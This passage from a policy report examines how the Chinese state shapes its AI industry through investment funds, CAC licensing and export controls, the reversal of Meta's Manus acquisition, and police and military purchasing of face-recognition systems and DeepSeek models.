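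The National AI Industry Investment Fund is much smaller, at 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, report that the industry and finance ministries set it up jointly. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages it. According to zhangxinyue, all of its money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds together counts the same 60 billion yuan twice.

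财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), an October article from the business news outlet Caixin, lists three direct investments by the AI fund, all in leading developers of large models. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised more than 50 billion according to The Information. It also joined a round that valued Moonshot at $35 billion. It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the Chinese business of Kling, a video-generation company owned by Kuaishou, which implies a value of roughly 123 billion yuan. All three companies were already succeeding when the fund invested, whereas early coverage, such as The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), presented it as a source of money for young companies. The fund may also have backed younger companies that it has not disclosed.

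A stake of 1.14% carries very few votes, but The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* lists other things a state investor can offer, including access to state-linked customers, regulatory protection and a signal that the company matters to the country. A company that wants these benefits has a reason to keep officials happy even when they could never outvote its founder. Several state investors may also buy in at once. Cheng (2026) reported in China Daily that Moonshot's new shareholders included a Beijing AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile.

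### Special management shares

A special management share, often called a golden share, gives the state more power than its size would suggest. The stake is typically around 1%, but it comes with rights such as a board seat or a veto over particular decisions. The social media company Weibo, for example, has told investors that a state-backed shareholder with 1% of one of its main Chinese subsidiaries can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

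A golden share's power depends on which decisions its veto covers. Suppose the state held one in an AI developer, with a board seat and a veto over content rules. The state's director would hear about new models early and could object to them in private, which might change the company's plans. But the state could not start a training run or replace the chief executive, so the project would not count as state-led under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test.

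Not every small state stake is a golden share. Cheng and Lim found shareholdings with special rights among the older companies they studied, but 财新网 gives only the price and size of the Kling stake. Without evidence of special rights, it makes sense to treat the AI fund's stakes as ordinary minority investments.

### What cities offer

Guangzhou's AI fund is an example of a city using its own money to raise more from other investors. The fund is worth 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), and the city will supply no more than 35% of that, or 40% together with its districts, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. The city plans to start with three smaller funds of between 500 million and 3 billion yuan, and has set a minimum return of 4% a year.

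Suppose one of these smaller funds has 1 billion yuan, including 400 million from the city and its districts, and buys 10% of a robot maker. The government's money accounts for 4% of the company, but the fund's manager votes the full 10%. The city probably cares more about whether the company builds its factory in Guangzhou than about those votes.

The new fund adds to a great deal of existing state money. Enterprises owned by the Guangzhou government already oversee more than 500 funds, and nearly 200 of those, with more than 160 billion yuan between them, treat AI as a priority. Other cities have similar arrangements:

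- Shanghai's three main industry funds chose 17 smaller funds in January 2026, six of them for AI. They planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan towards a combined total of 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026).
- Shanghai also has a 10 billion yuan fund for future industries with a 15-year term, which the government finances entirely, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025).
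- In June 2026, nine enterprises owned by the city of Beijing and one of its districts set up a 22 billion yuan fund for advanced industry and the reform of state-owned firms. Wuhan started a 1 billion yuan fund for AI and robots the same month. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金*, describes both.

Cities also give grants, as Shenzhen has done for research and model training. A grant gives a city less power over a company than a stake does, because the city has no shares to vote and no claim on later profits. The city has influence mainly because the company may want another grant.

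### Vouchers and the national computing network

A computing voucher is a subsidy that a company can spend only on computing time. If a city's scheme covers half the cost, a start-up that needs 2 million yuan of computing time pays 1 million and the city pays the rest. The city can decide which companies and data centres are eligible, so it can favour local firms or data centres that use Chinese chips. The voucher gives the city no control over what a company trains beyond the conditions written into the scheme.

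*Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI by the American research institute RAND, lists vouchers alongside pilot zones, public laboratories, research grants and many other forms of state support. It also describes the National Integrated Computing Network, which is supposed to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. A company in Shanghai could then run a job on idle chips in a distant province instead of waiting for a local data centre.

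The older scheme to place data centres in western China, called Eastern Data, Western Computing, shows how hard it is to organise computing power. Developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

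If the computing network worked as planned, it could give the state a stronger hold over AI developers than any of its shareholdings. When chips are scarce, whoever schedules them can decide whose training run goes first. The state does not yet have that power, because large companies such as Alibaba and Huawei run their own data centres. Pooling many weak or incompatible chips also can't produce a good training cluster. In June 2025, RAND reported that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

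### How much of the money comes from the state

The state's share of AI investment has grown partly because other investors have left. Deals that included foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023, according to Wang. American limits on investment in China explain some of the fall. The share of Chinese venture fundraising done in dollars also fell, from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

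Private Chinese investors were poorly placed to replace them. New rules in 2018 cut off a major source of domestic money for venture funds, and the government's 2021 crackdown on technology companies made investors more cautious. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of the new money that outside investors put into Chinese venture funds of all kinds.

The best-known measure of state investment in Chinese AI comes from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, Tng and George (2026) found that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 but more than 140 in 2025. In *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, Lazarus (2026) called this a roughly fifteenfold rise and attributed it to a decade-long shift in government policy.

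The rise is real, but 140 deals is only about 14% of the 1,013 AI deals that PitchBook recorded that year. Even that share may be slightly too high, because PitchBook's breakdown by type of investor seems to count some deals more than once. It lists 1,205 deals involving venture capital firms, which is more than the total.

The 14% figure is also far below the 82% for venture funds. The two figures measure different things, and the gap is probably because much state money reaches start-ups indirectly. When a guidance fund gives money to a private manager, who then invests in a start-up, a record of the deal may show only the manager's name. Beraja and colleagues found that only about 20% of government funds' investments in AI companies were direct, so a count of deals with visible government investors would miss many of the rest.

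Tng and George put deals with foreign investors at only 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak, between 2018 and 2021. The share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025. Their series covers only AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain why it is so much lower than the other series, so the two probably also define foreign participation differently. Both show a fall up to 2023, but it would be wrong to say that foreigners once supplied more than half of the money for Chinese AI.

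### State money next to company spending

State funds are large compared with venture capital, but much less so compared with the budgets of big technology companies. All investors together put about $10.5 billion into Chinese AI start-ups in 2025, so the national AI fund's $8.2 billion could affect that market significantly, even spread over several years. But Tencent alone spent 18 billion yuan on AI in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, according to The Next Web. Its spending over those two years would nearly equal the whole fund. Alibaba's three-year plan of about $52 billion is larger than the third phase of the Big Fund, at $47.5 billion.

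American private spending is larger still. RAND compares Chinese company spending with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, whose announced investment is between $100 billion and $500 billion. The lower figure is about what the Big Fund has raised in three phases since 2014. Stargate's figures are for announced investment, not money spent, but so are those for many Chinese funds. Tng and George also see a widening gap in venture capital, because American developers of large models keep raising very large sums while Chinese AI investment is less than half its 2021 peak of $23.3 billion.

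State money matters most to companies without a profitable business to fund them, such as chipmakers, robot makers and young model developers. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their own profits, so they have little need for guidance funds.

### Do government investors choose well?

The most detailed evidence on which companies receive government money comes from Beraja and colleagues, who combined two databases of venture deals with China's company registration records. Because much of the money passes through other funds, they traced each investment through up to four layers of ownership. This let them link more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or services. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

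They then compared AI companies backed by government funds, those backed by private funds and those with no venture backing, measuring performance mainly by the number of software products each company had made. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had made about three times as many products as government-backed ones. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed ones still had the higher total.

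Percentage growth favors companies that start small. A company that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 24 grows by 300% but adds nearly twice as many products. A count of products is also a poor measure of their quality. The results suggest that government funds weren't simply investing in companies with no prospects, but they don't show that the money caused the growth. Officials may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway or that already expected public contracts.

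Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more widely and are relatively common in poorer ones. A good company far from Shenzhen or Shanghai may therefore find a government investor when no private fund is interested. Both kinds of fund did better with companies in their own area, which suggests that local knowledge helps.

Private investors seem to pay attention to which AI companies the government funds. Among AI companies that received both government and private money, 71% got the government money first. Private investment was also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that investors value the government's choice of company more than the money itself. This is plausible, especially as the effect was stronger for companies with little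 software to show. But some government funds have instructions to invest at an early stage, so they would often invest first even if private investors ignored them.

The larger problem is the study's broad definition of an AI company. The study identified about 1.4 million of them by searching company descriptions for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". China's industry ministry counted just over 6,600 in mid-2026, according to Caixin. The broad definition helps explain why the study found $184 billion of government investment in AI between 2000 and 2023. PitchBook counted only about $105 billion of venture investment in Chinese AI, public and private, from 2016 to 2023. The study is therefore better evidence about state support for digital technology in general than about frontier AI. Its data also end before most of the boom in large language models.

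Beraja and colleagues warn that it is still unclear whether the returns justify the spending, or whether other policies would have worked better. They also note that giving officials so much discretion creates a risk of corruption.

### Waste, or policy that works?

RAND concludes that innovation at private companies has driven most of the growth in Chinese AI, while state support has made the industry more competitive. This is a judgement by specialists, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed over the same decade without the subsidies. But the history of the leading model developers supports it. DeepSeek's founder refused outside money for years, and the national AI fund bought into DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling only after they were prominent. RAND expects China to remain at least a close second to the United States in AI.

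The evidence of waste is strongest for computing power. RAND criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies, which is consistent with the data centres being half empty. By mid-2023, Chinese developers had also released at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world total, and many were nearly identical. Baidu's Robin Li called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power", though he had a commercial interest in having fewer rivals.

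Wang accepts much of this but thinks the apparent bubble is also industrial policy working as intended. Once the central government names a priority, cities, investors and founders rush into it. Most of the companies fail, but the competition lowers prices, builds up suppliers and pushes the survivors to sell abroad. The model is the electric car industry, where about 500 ventures emerged between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, but in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. In AI, Wang credits the crowded market with cutting the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%. In February 2026, those models handled more traffic than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

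This explains well how waste at individual companies can still produce a strong industry, but it is less convincing as an account of what the government intended. The leadership has campaigned against ruinous price competition, and the NDRC has told cities to avoid duplicate investment and made new data centres harder to approve. Wang points out that many observers doubt the state will enforce these measures strictly, since overcapacity also spreads technology through the economy. Even if the state tolerates overcapacity for that reason, it may not have planned it. Competition between private companies might also have cut prices sharply without the state funds.

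The comparison with cars works best for robots. More than 150 manufacturers entered the market for humanoid robots within two years of the government issuing guidelines in 2023, and investors put about 50 billion yuan into Chinese robotics and related start-ups in the first nine months of 2025. Many of these companies will probably fail, but their suppliers and engineers can move to the survivors. However, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) expects foreign governments to impose tariffs and other barriers on Chinese exports if the country's factories keep producing more than it can buy.

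The comparison with carmaking is weakest for frontier models, because chips are scarce. A failed car factory didn't stop BYD from building another one. But while export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, a leading developer can't easily replace those that sit idle in provincial data centres. Spreading money across many cities and companies is therefore a poor way to assemble the computing power for one very large training run, though it is a reasonable way to find good robot makers.

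## Licences, approvals and vetoes over AI companies

Chinese officials have firmer power over AI companies as regulators than as shareholders. They can keep a chatbot off the market, and in 2026 the planning agency undid a $2 billion takeover that had already closed. Most published rules apply when a company offers a product to the public and put few limits on what it trains in private. Officials also seem to use some powers known only from press reports.

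### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The internet regulator (the CAC) and six other bodies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English translation. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

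Suppose a start-up has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define this phrase, but it would almost certainly cover a chatbot open to everyone. The start-up must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm, a procedure that dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. It then applies through the local office of the CAC to have the service entered on a national list. This last step is called filing, but it works much like a licence because the company must complete it before launch.

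A second company that builds a travel app on the start-up's model only has to register the app with the local office and then show users the model's name and filing number, because the underlying model is already on the national list. A bank that uses the model only for its own staff generally needs neither procedure. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *外资企业大模型落地中国*, notes that the position is less clear for companies that sell AI to other businesses, because the measures don't define "the public" and lawyers disagree about whether it includes business customers.

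The content tests are the most distinctively Chinese part of the process. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. A standards body associated with the CAC turned these broad duties into detailed technical requirements. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that specialised CAC teams then audited companies, focusing strongly on how often their models answered politically sensitive questions acceptably. They suggest that officials may worry less about an occasional chatbot slip than about a viral post, because a chatbot's answer reaches only one user.

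A company can't easily pass such a test by adding a filter at the end of development, so the rules also affect how it builds the model. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. Article 7 also requires providers to use lawful sources of training data and to take steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity.

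The duties continue after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models produce. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which users can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, from implicit labels in the file's data, which software can find even if a user has cropped out the visible one.

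Regulators enforce these rules. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign whose targets included models that companies had launched without filing. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that by June, platforms and AI companies in Shanghai, supervised by the city's regulators, had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal material and over 2,700 AI agents.

### How many services have approval

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications built on models that had already been filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Singer and Sheehan and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

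| Period | New filings | Average per month | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | – | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 |

These are counts of services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) warns against reading them as the number of models or companies. They also cover only successful applications, so the rise could equally mean that the CAC has become quicker or more lenient, or that more companies are applying.

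Foreign companies can get approval, usually by working with a Chinese partner. Mercedes-Benz, for example, used a ByteDance model for its in-car assistant. Apple received approval for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026 and completed registration for tablets and laptops in November. The Chinese release was planned for December. Apple had trained a language model for China with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report cited in *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026).

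### AI companions, and the missing national law

On 15 July 2026, new rules took effect for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. They don't apply to customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

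- A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- It may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.
- It must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been using the service, after every two hours of continuous use.
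- If a user seems to be in danger of suicide, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings before listing it. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company could easily afford, so the power to suspend a service or remove it from app stores matters much more.

China still regulates AI through rules like these, each aimed at a particular kind of service, and has no comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan say that the government delayed its plans for one after ChatGPT appeared, when it was trying to help Chinese developers catch up. In October 2025 the legislature instead added an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. The article supports AI development and calls for attention to ethics and the monitoring of risks. Because there is no single AI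 law, ministries can change much of the system without new legislation.

### Rules that reach research and exports

In spring 2026, ten departments issued measures on ethics review that could affect more than public products. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes them as turning abstract principles into procedures that officials can check. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work also needs review by outside experts. An August 2025 draft listed research on highly autonomous decision-making systems among the work that would need expert review. If officials interpreted such a category broadly, ethics review could delay research on very capable AI long before anyone tried to sell it.

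In October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that would face export controls. It included 23 AI technologies, which covered large models, agents and computing clusters and included AI that writes and alters malicious code on its own. In answers reproduced in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the commerce ministry said most AI technology could still leave China freely. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and companies wanting to release a controlled technology as open source would get automatic licences.

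A Chinese developer with a restricted model could therefore sell the model's answers to a bank in Brazil over the internet without an export licence. It would need a licence to install the model on the bank's own servers, because that would move the technology itself out of China.

Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports, citing state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open-source releases and overseas licensing within about a week of the draft's publication. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models with the commerce ministry. The list was still open for public comment at the time, so the companies either used an existing procedure or chose not to wait for the new one. Registration gives officials notice of a release even when approval is automatic, and they could later make approval harder to get.

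### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

The clearest use of a veto against an AI company came when China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion.

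The planning agency (the NDRC), the commerce ministry and the competition regulator began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, although it had already closed and Meta had built some of Manus's technology into its products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the decision, who told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and who thought the order was mainly a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump.

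Meta and Manus unwound the acquisition. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again to comply with regulators "in specific parts of the world", and that it had to delete some user data created since the acquisition. The order may well have been a warning too, but the unnamed source underestimated its practical effect.

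It is less clear why the order worked on an American buyer and a Singapore-based company. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* cites a Financial Times report that China had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. This may be one reason, since it would have given officials strong leverage over the founders, whatever Meta wanted.

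By October, Manus had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). The Chinese government had prevented an American company from keeping a promising team, and some of Manus's work was returning to China. Founders now have good reason to doubt that moving to Singapore will let them escape Chinese regulators.

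### Investment, chips and travel

The evidence for several other controls is weaker because it comes mostly from press reports, often citing unnamed sources. The table separates what official documents or companies have disclosed from what the press has reported.

| Control | On the public record | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | The NDRC's order on Manus, and Manus's statement that it would comply | The motives behind the order |
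| American investment | A general duty, in the 2023 measures, to follow foreign-investment law | Approval required since April 2026 for strategic AI companies |
| Choice of chips | Encouragement, in the 2023 measures, to use "safe and reliable" chips | Official pressure on companies over what they buy |
| Travel | Nothing in the 2023 measures | DeepSeek staff giving up passports, researchers told to avoid the United States, the bar on Manus's founders |

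The reported approval rule for American investment would extend state power beyond the Manus order, which concerned the sale of a whole company, by letting officials block even a small investment. But without a published text, it's hard to know which companies count as strategic or how often officials refuse.

Pressure over chips is especially hard to measure. China Money Network describes Beijing as restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, which could mean either orders or advice. American export controls also restrict these chips, so a company that switches to Huawei may be responding to either government. If Beijing did force such a switch, it could seriously harm the company, since developers had trained very few models on Huawei hardware by mid-2025.

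Singer and Sheehan relay reports that some DeepSeek employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. They also describe directives for leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to recruit its staff. These reports are plausible, especially after the Manus case, but it is unclear from them how many people the limits affect or whether they are still in force.

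### What a veto can and cannot do

These powers let the state stop or delay a product, or exclude a company from the market. A developer may also have to retrain a model to pass a content test. But a regulator can't make a laboratory train a better model by refusing to license a worse one. Better models require researchers, chips and good ideas, and several of these controls make at least one of those harder to get. For example, a researcher who can't travel may learn less from foreign colleagues, and a company that can't take American money may have less to spend on computing.

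Keeping foreign companies out can help Chinese developers indirectly. Singer and Sheehan note that censorship and regulation protected Chinese technology companies from Western competitors, which let them grow quickly at home. But a protected company has to use its advantage well, and competition between Chinese developers has probably done more to improve their models than the absence of foreign rivals.

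The filing system also has a gap that matters for forecasts about human-level AI. A laboratory that trained an extremely capable model and used it only for its own research would not have to file it under the 2023 measures, because it would not be offering a service to the public. The ethics rules might apply, and officials could always contact the laboratory informally. But the filing system, which is the best-developed part of Chinese AI regulation, would not be enough to make the project state-led.

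### Does policy swing between control and growth?

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle. Leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they think China is behind technologically and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel confident about both technology and the economy. If this is right, observers could partly predict how strictly Beijing will use its powers.

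The years from 2020 to 2022 fit the argument fairly well. Chinese companies led the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The government punished its largest internet companies, and the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the government also had other reasons to tighten control, including Xi's campaign against inequality and the Party's centenary in 2021.

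The best evidence for the theory comes from 2023. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, and economic growth had fallen to 3.1% the year before. In April, the CAC proposed generative AI rules that would have required all training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no language model could achieve. After academics criticised the draft and companies such as Baidu lobbied against it, the final version in July required companies only to take effective measures to improve their training data in these respects. But the strict draft came five months after ChatGPT, when the theory would already predict leniency. Singer and Sheehan's explanation is that regulators followed their old habits at first. The softer final version may be due as much to lobbying as to a change of mood among the leadership.

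The theory has been harder to test since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Chinese AI looked strong while the economy looked weak, and Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that these conditions push policy in opposite directions. They saw early signs of tighter control, including the labelling rules and the restrictions on DeepSeek, but did not claim to know which condition would influence policy more.

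The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The government tightened control over takeovers, companion apps and technology exports, while the CAC's list of approved services grew faster than ever. Officials also seem to have listened to companies about the export list. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that lawyers quoted by state media said the published draft reflected several of the companies' concerns, though state media have an interest in presenting it that way.

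Neither the growth in approvals nor the restrictions on foreign deals settle the question. Singer and Sheehan themselves read an earlier rise in approvals as a sign that the CAC had become confident in its ability to control content. A confident government might block the sale of Manus because it could bear the consequences, but one that felt behind would have at least as much reason to keep its best engineers.

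The cycle therefore describes well how Beijing regulated AI at home up to 2023, but it is based on very few swings. In 2026, officials instead seem to be loosening some controls and tightening others depending on the risk. They approve ordinary chatbots in large numbers, restrict companion apps out of concern about children and dependence, and block foreign deals because they fear losing technology to the United States. If that fear keeps growing, a Chinese laboratory that made a major breakthrough could expect closer supervision of its staff, investors and exports, even if the economy was weak and Beijing was otherwise trying to help companies grow.

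## Government, police and army as users of AI

A government can also shape AI by buying it. A contract gives a company money, a problem to solve, and sometimes data it couldn't get anywhere else. The best Chinese evidence comes from face recognition, where police contracts led companies to release more products for ordinary customers as well as for the state. There is much less evidence that government buying has shaped language models. The police and the armed forces are trying them, but most published contracts are small, and some officers doubt the systems are reliable.

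### How police data helped face-recognition companies

A company needs footage of a huge number of faces, from many angles, to train a good face-recognition system. Chinese police have this footage from their street cameras. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The company that builds such a system may be able to reuse the data, or the algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product, such as software that tracks shoppers around a store. But the contract could also slow the company's commercial work, because engineers working on a police system have less time for anything else.

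Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested which effect was stronger. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and linked them to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's new products using the official software register and trained a neural network to classify the products as commercial, government or general.

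The researchers called a police contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then counted the products companies released before and after their first police contract, and checked whether the increase was larger for companies with data-rich contracts. Because both groups had won police contracts, the comparison largely removes the effect of benefits that any such contract brings, such as money, prestige and official contacts.

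Three years after a data-scarce contract, companies had released about 5.8 more commercial products than would otherwise have been expected, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2% of what these companies had made before, is the study's estimate of the effect of extra government data. The same companies also released 2.9 more government products, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

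The companies with data-rich contracts were already older and larger, but the two groups' output had been growing at similar rates before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues excluded Beijing and Shanghai, left out companies working in their home province, and adjusted for contract value and local wealth. A causal effect is therefore likely, but its size is less certain. The margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the estimate at 18 months was too small to distinguish from zero.

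The study's main weakness is that it counts cameras near the police agency rather than measuring the data a company received or kept. Under the Yitu contract that Cheng and Lim describe, the company could keep neither the data nor the custom code. A company that obeyed such terms could reuse only what its engineers had learned. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang himself calls the idea that companies reuse their algorithms "our speculation". There is good evidence that data-rich contracts helped companies, but less evidence about how they helped.

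### Unrest, surveillance and innovation

A companion study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why the police were buying by combining the procurement and software records with a database of political unrest. It found that police bought more face-recognition systems and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after local unrest. Police agencies that had bought more face-recognition systems later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

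It is hard to tell whether the systems then prevented unrest, because police buy them where they already expect trouble. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is not affected by police purchases. Weather that normally encourages unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought a lot of face recognition. AI bought by other local agencies made no such difference.

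The companies benefited too. Two years after a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about 10 more software products (an increase of 48.6%), some of them commercial. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. The 48.6% measures the whole increase after a contract, while the 20.2% in the earlier study measures only the part due to extra data, so the two figures are not comparable.

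Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They had to infer the political motive for the contracts from their timing, and most of the new products were small improvements.

### Would the same happen with language models?

Both studies concern an industry in which the state had unusually valuable data and was an important customer. Developers of language models depend less on the state, both for data and as a customer. Their models learn mostly from text, much of which companies can collect from the internet, and developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance have hundreds of millions of users of their own. Police case files might improve a tool for writing police reports but would add little to a general-purpose model.

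Government data could matter more for specialised models. Beraja and colleagues suggest that their mechanism may also apply to health records and satellite data, which governments collect in large quantities. A hospital system that opened its records to one developer could give that developer a real advantage in medical AI. But this is a prediction from their theory, and their data end in 2019, before the boom in language models.

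### Language models in police stations and state companies

DeepSeek's models, which became successful in early 2025, gave public bodies a cheap Chinese system to try. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that both the public and private sectors, including large state-owned enterprises, adopted the models widely that year. A senior engineer at the state aircraft maker AVIC, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

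Police forces are testing DeepSeek. Some want it to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video, while others use it to combine case data, write incident reports or advise officers on the street. Articles in Chinese police journals describe the more ambitious aim of using data on traffic, online behaviour and population to predict trouble and act before it happens.

Actual use seems much more modest. According to Cheung and Lau, most of these projects are still pilots, police work still depends heavily on manpower, and officers mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. This is plausible, but their source is a 2024 book published before police forces began adopting DeepSeek, so it can support the point about manpower but not the one about how officers use the model. The journal articles are also weak evidence of daily practice, because several of them argue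 for what the police should do.

Money is another constraint, since the cities that left SenseTime's bills unpaid would also have to pay for any large new systems based on language models. A chatbot that drafts reports is much cheaper than a network of cameras, which may help explain why drafting is the common use.

This kind of adoption also gives the state little influence over the developer. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so a police bureau can download one and pay another company to install it. DeepSeek doesn't have to be paid, sign a contract or change its next model to suit the police.

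Censorship depends even less on government purchases, since the rules on generative AI make companies responsible for what their models produce. But the state does buy tools for monitoring what people do online. Some of the clearest descriptions of these tools come from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes one request for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin and their use of software that gets around internet censorship. Another request was for a way to recover deleted data from phones. It is unclear whether the targets were soldiers or civilians.

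Most of the PLA's requests for physical surveillance seem to be for guarding its own bases. The PLA has asked for cameras that can recognise people wearing masks, and storage for five million faces. One request was for visitor terminals that could exchange information with the police's mobile network, so a system for guarding a base can become part of wider surveillance.

### What military-civil fusion means

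Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, companies and people between the civilian economy and the armed forces. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi has made it central to his defence policy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes its two main aims as giving the PLA access to civilian technology and making the old state-owned defence companies compete with newcomers. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals seem unchanged.

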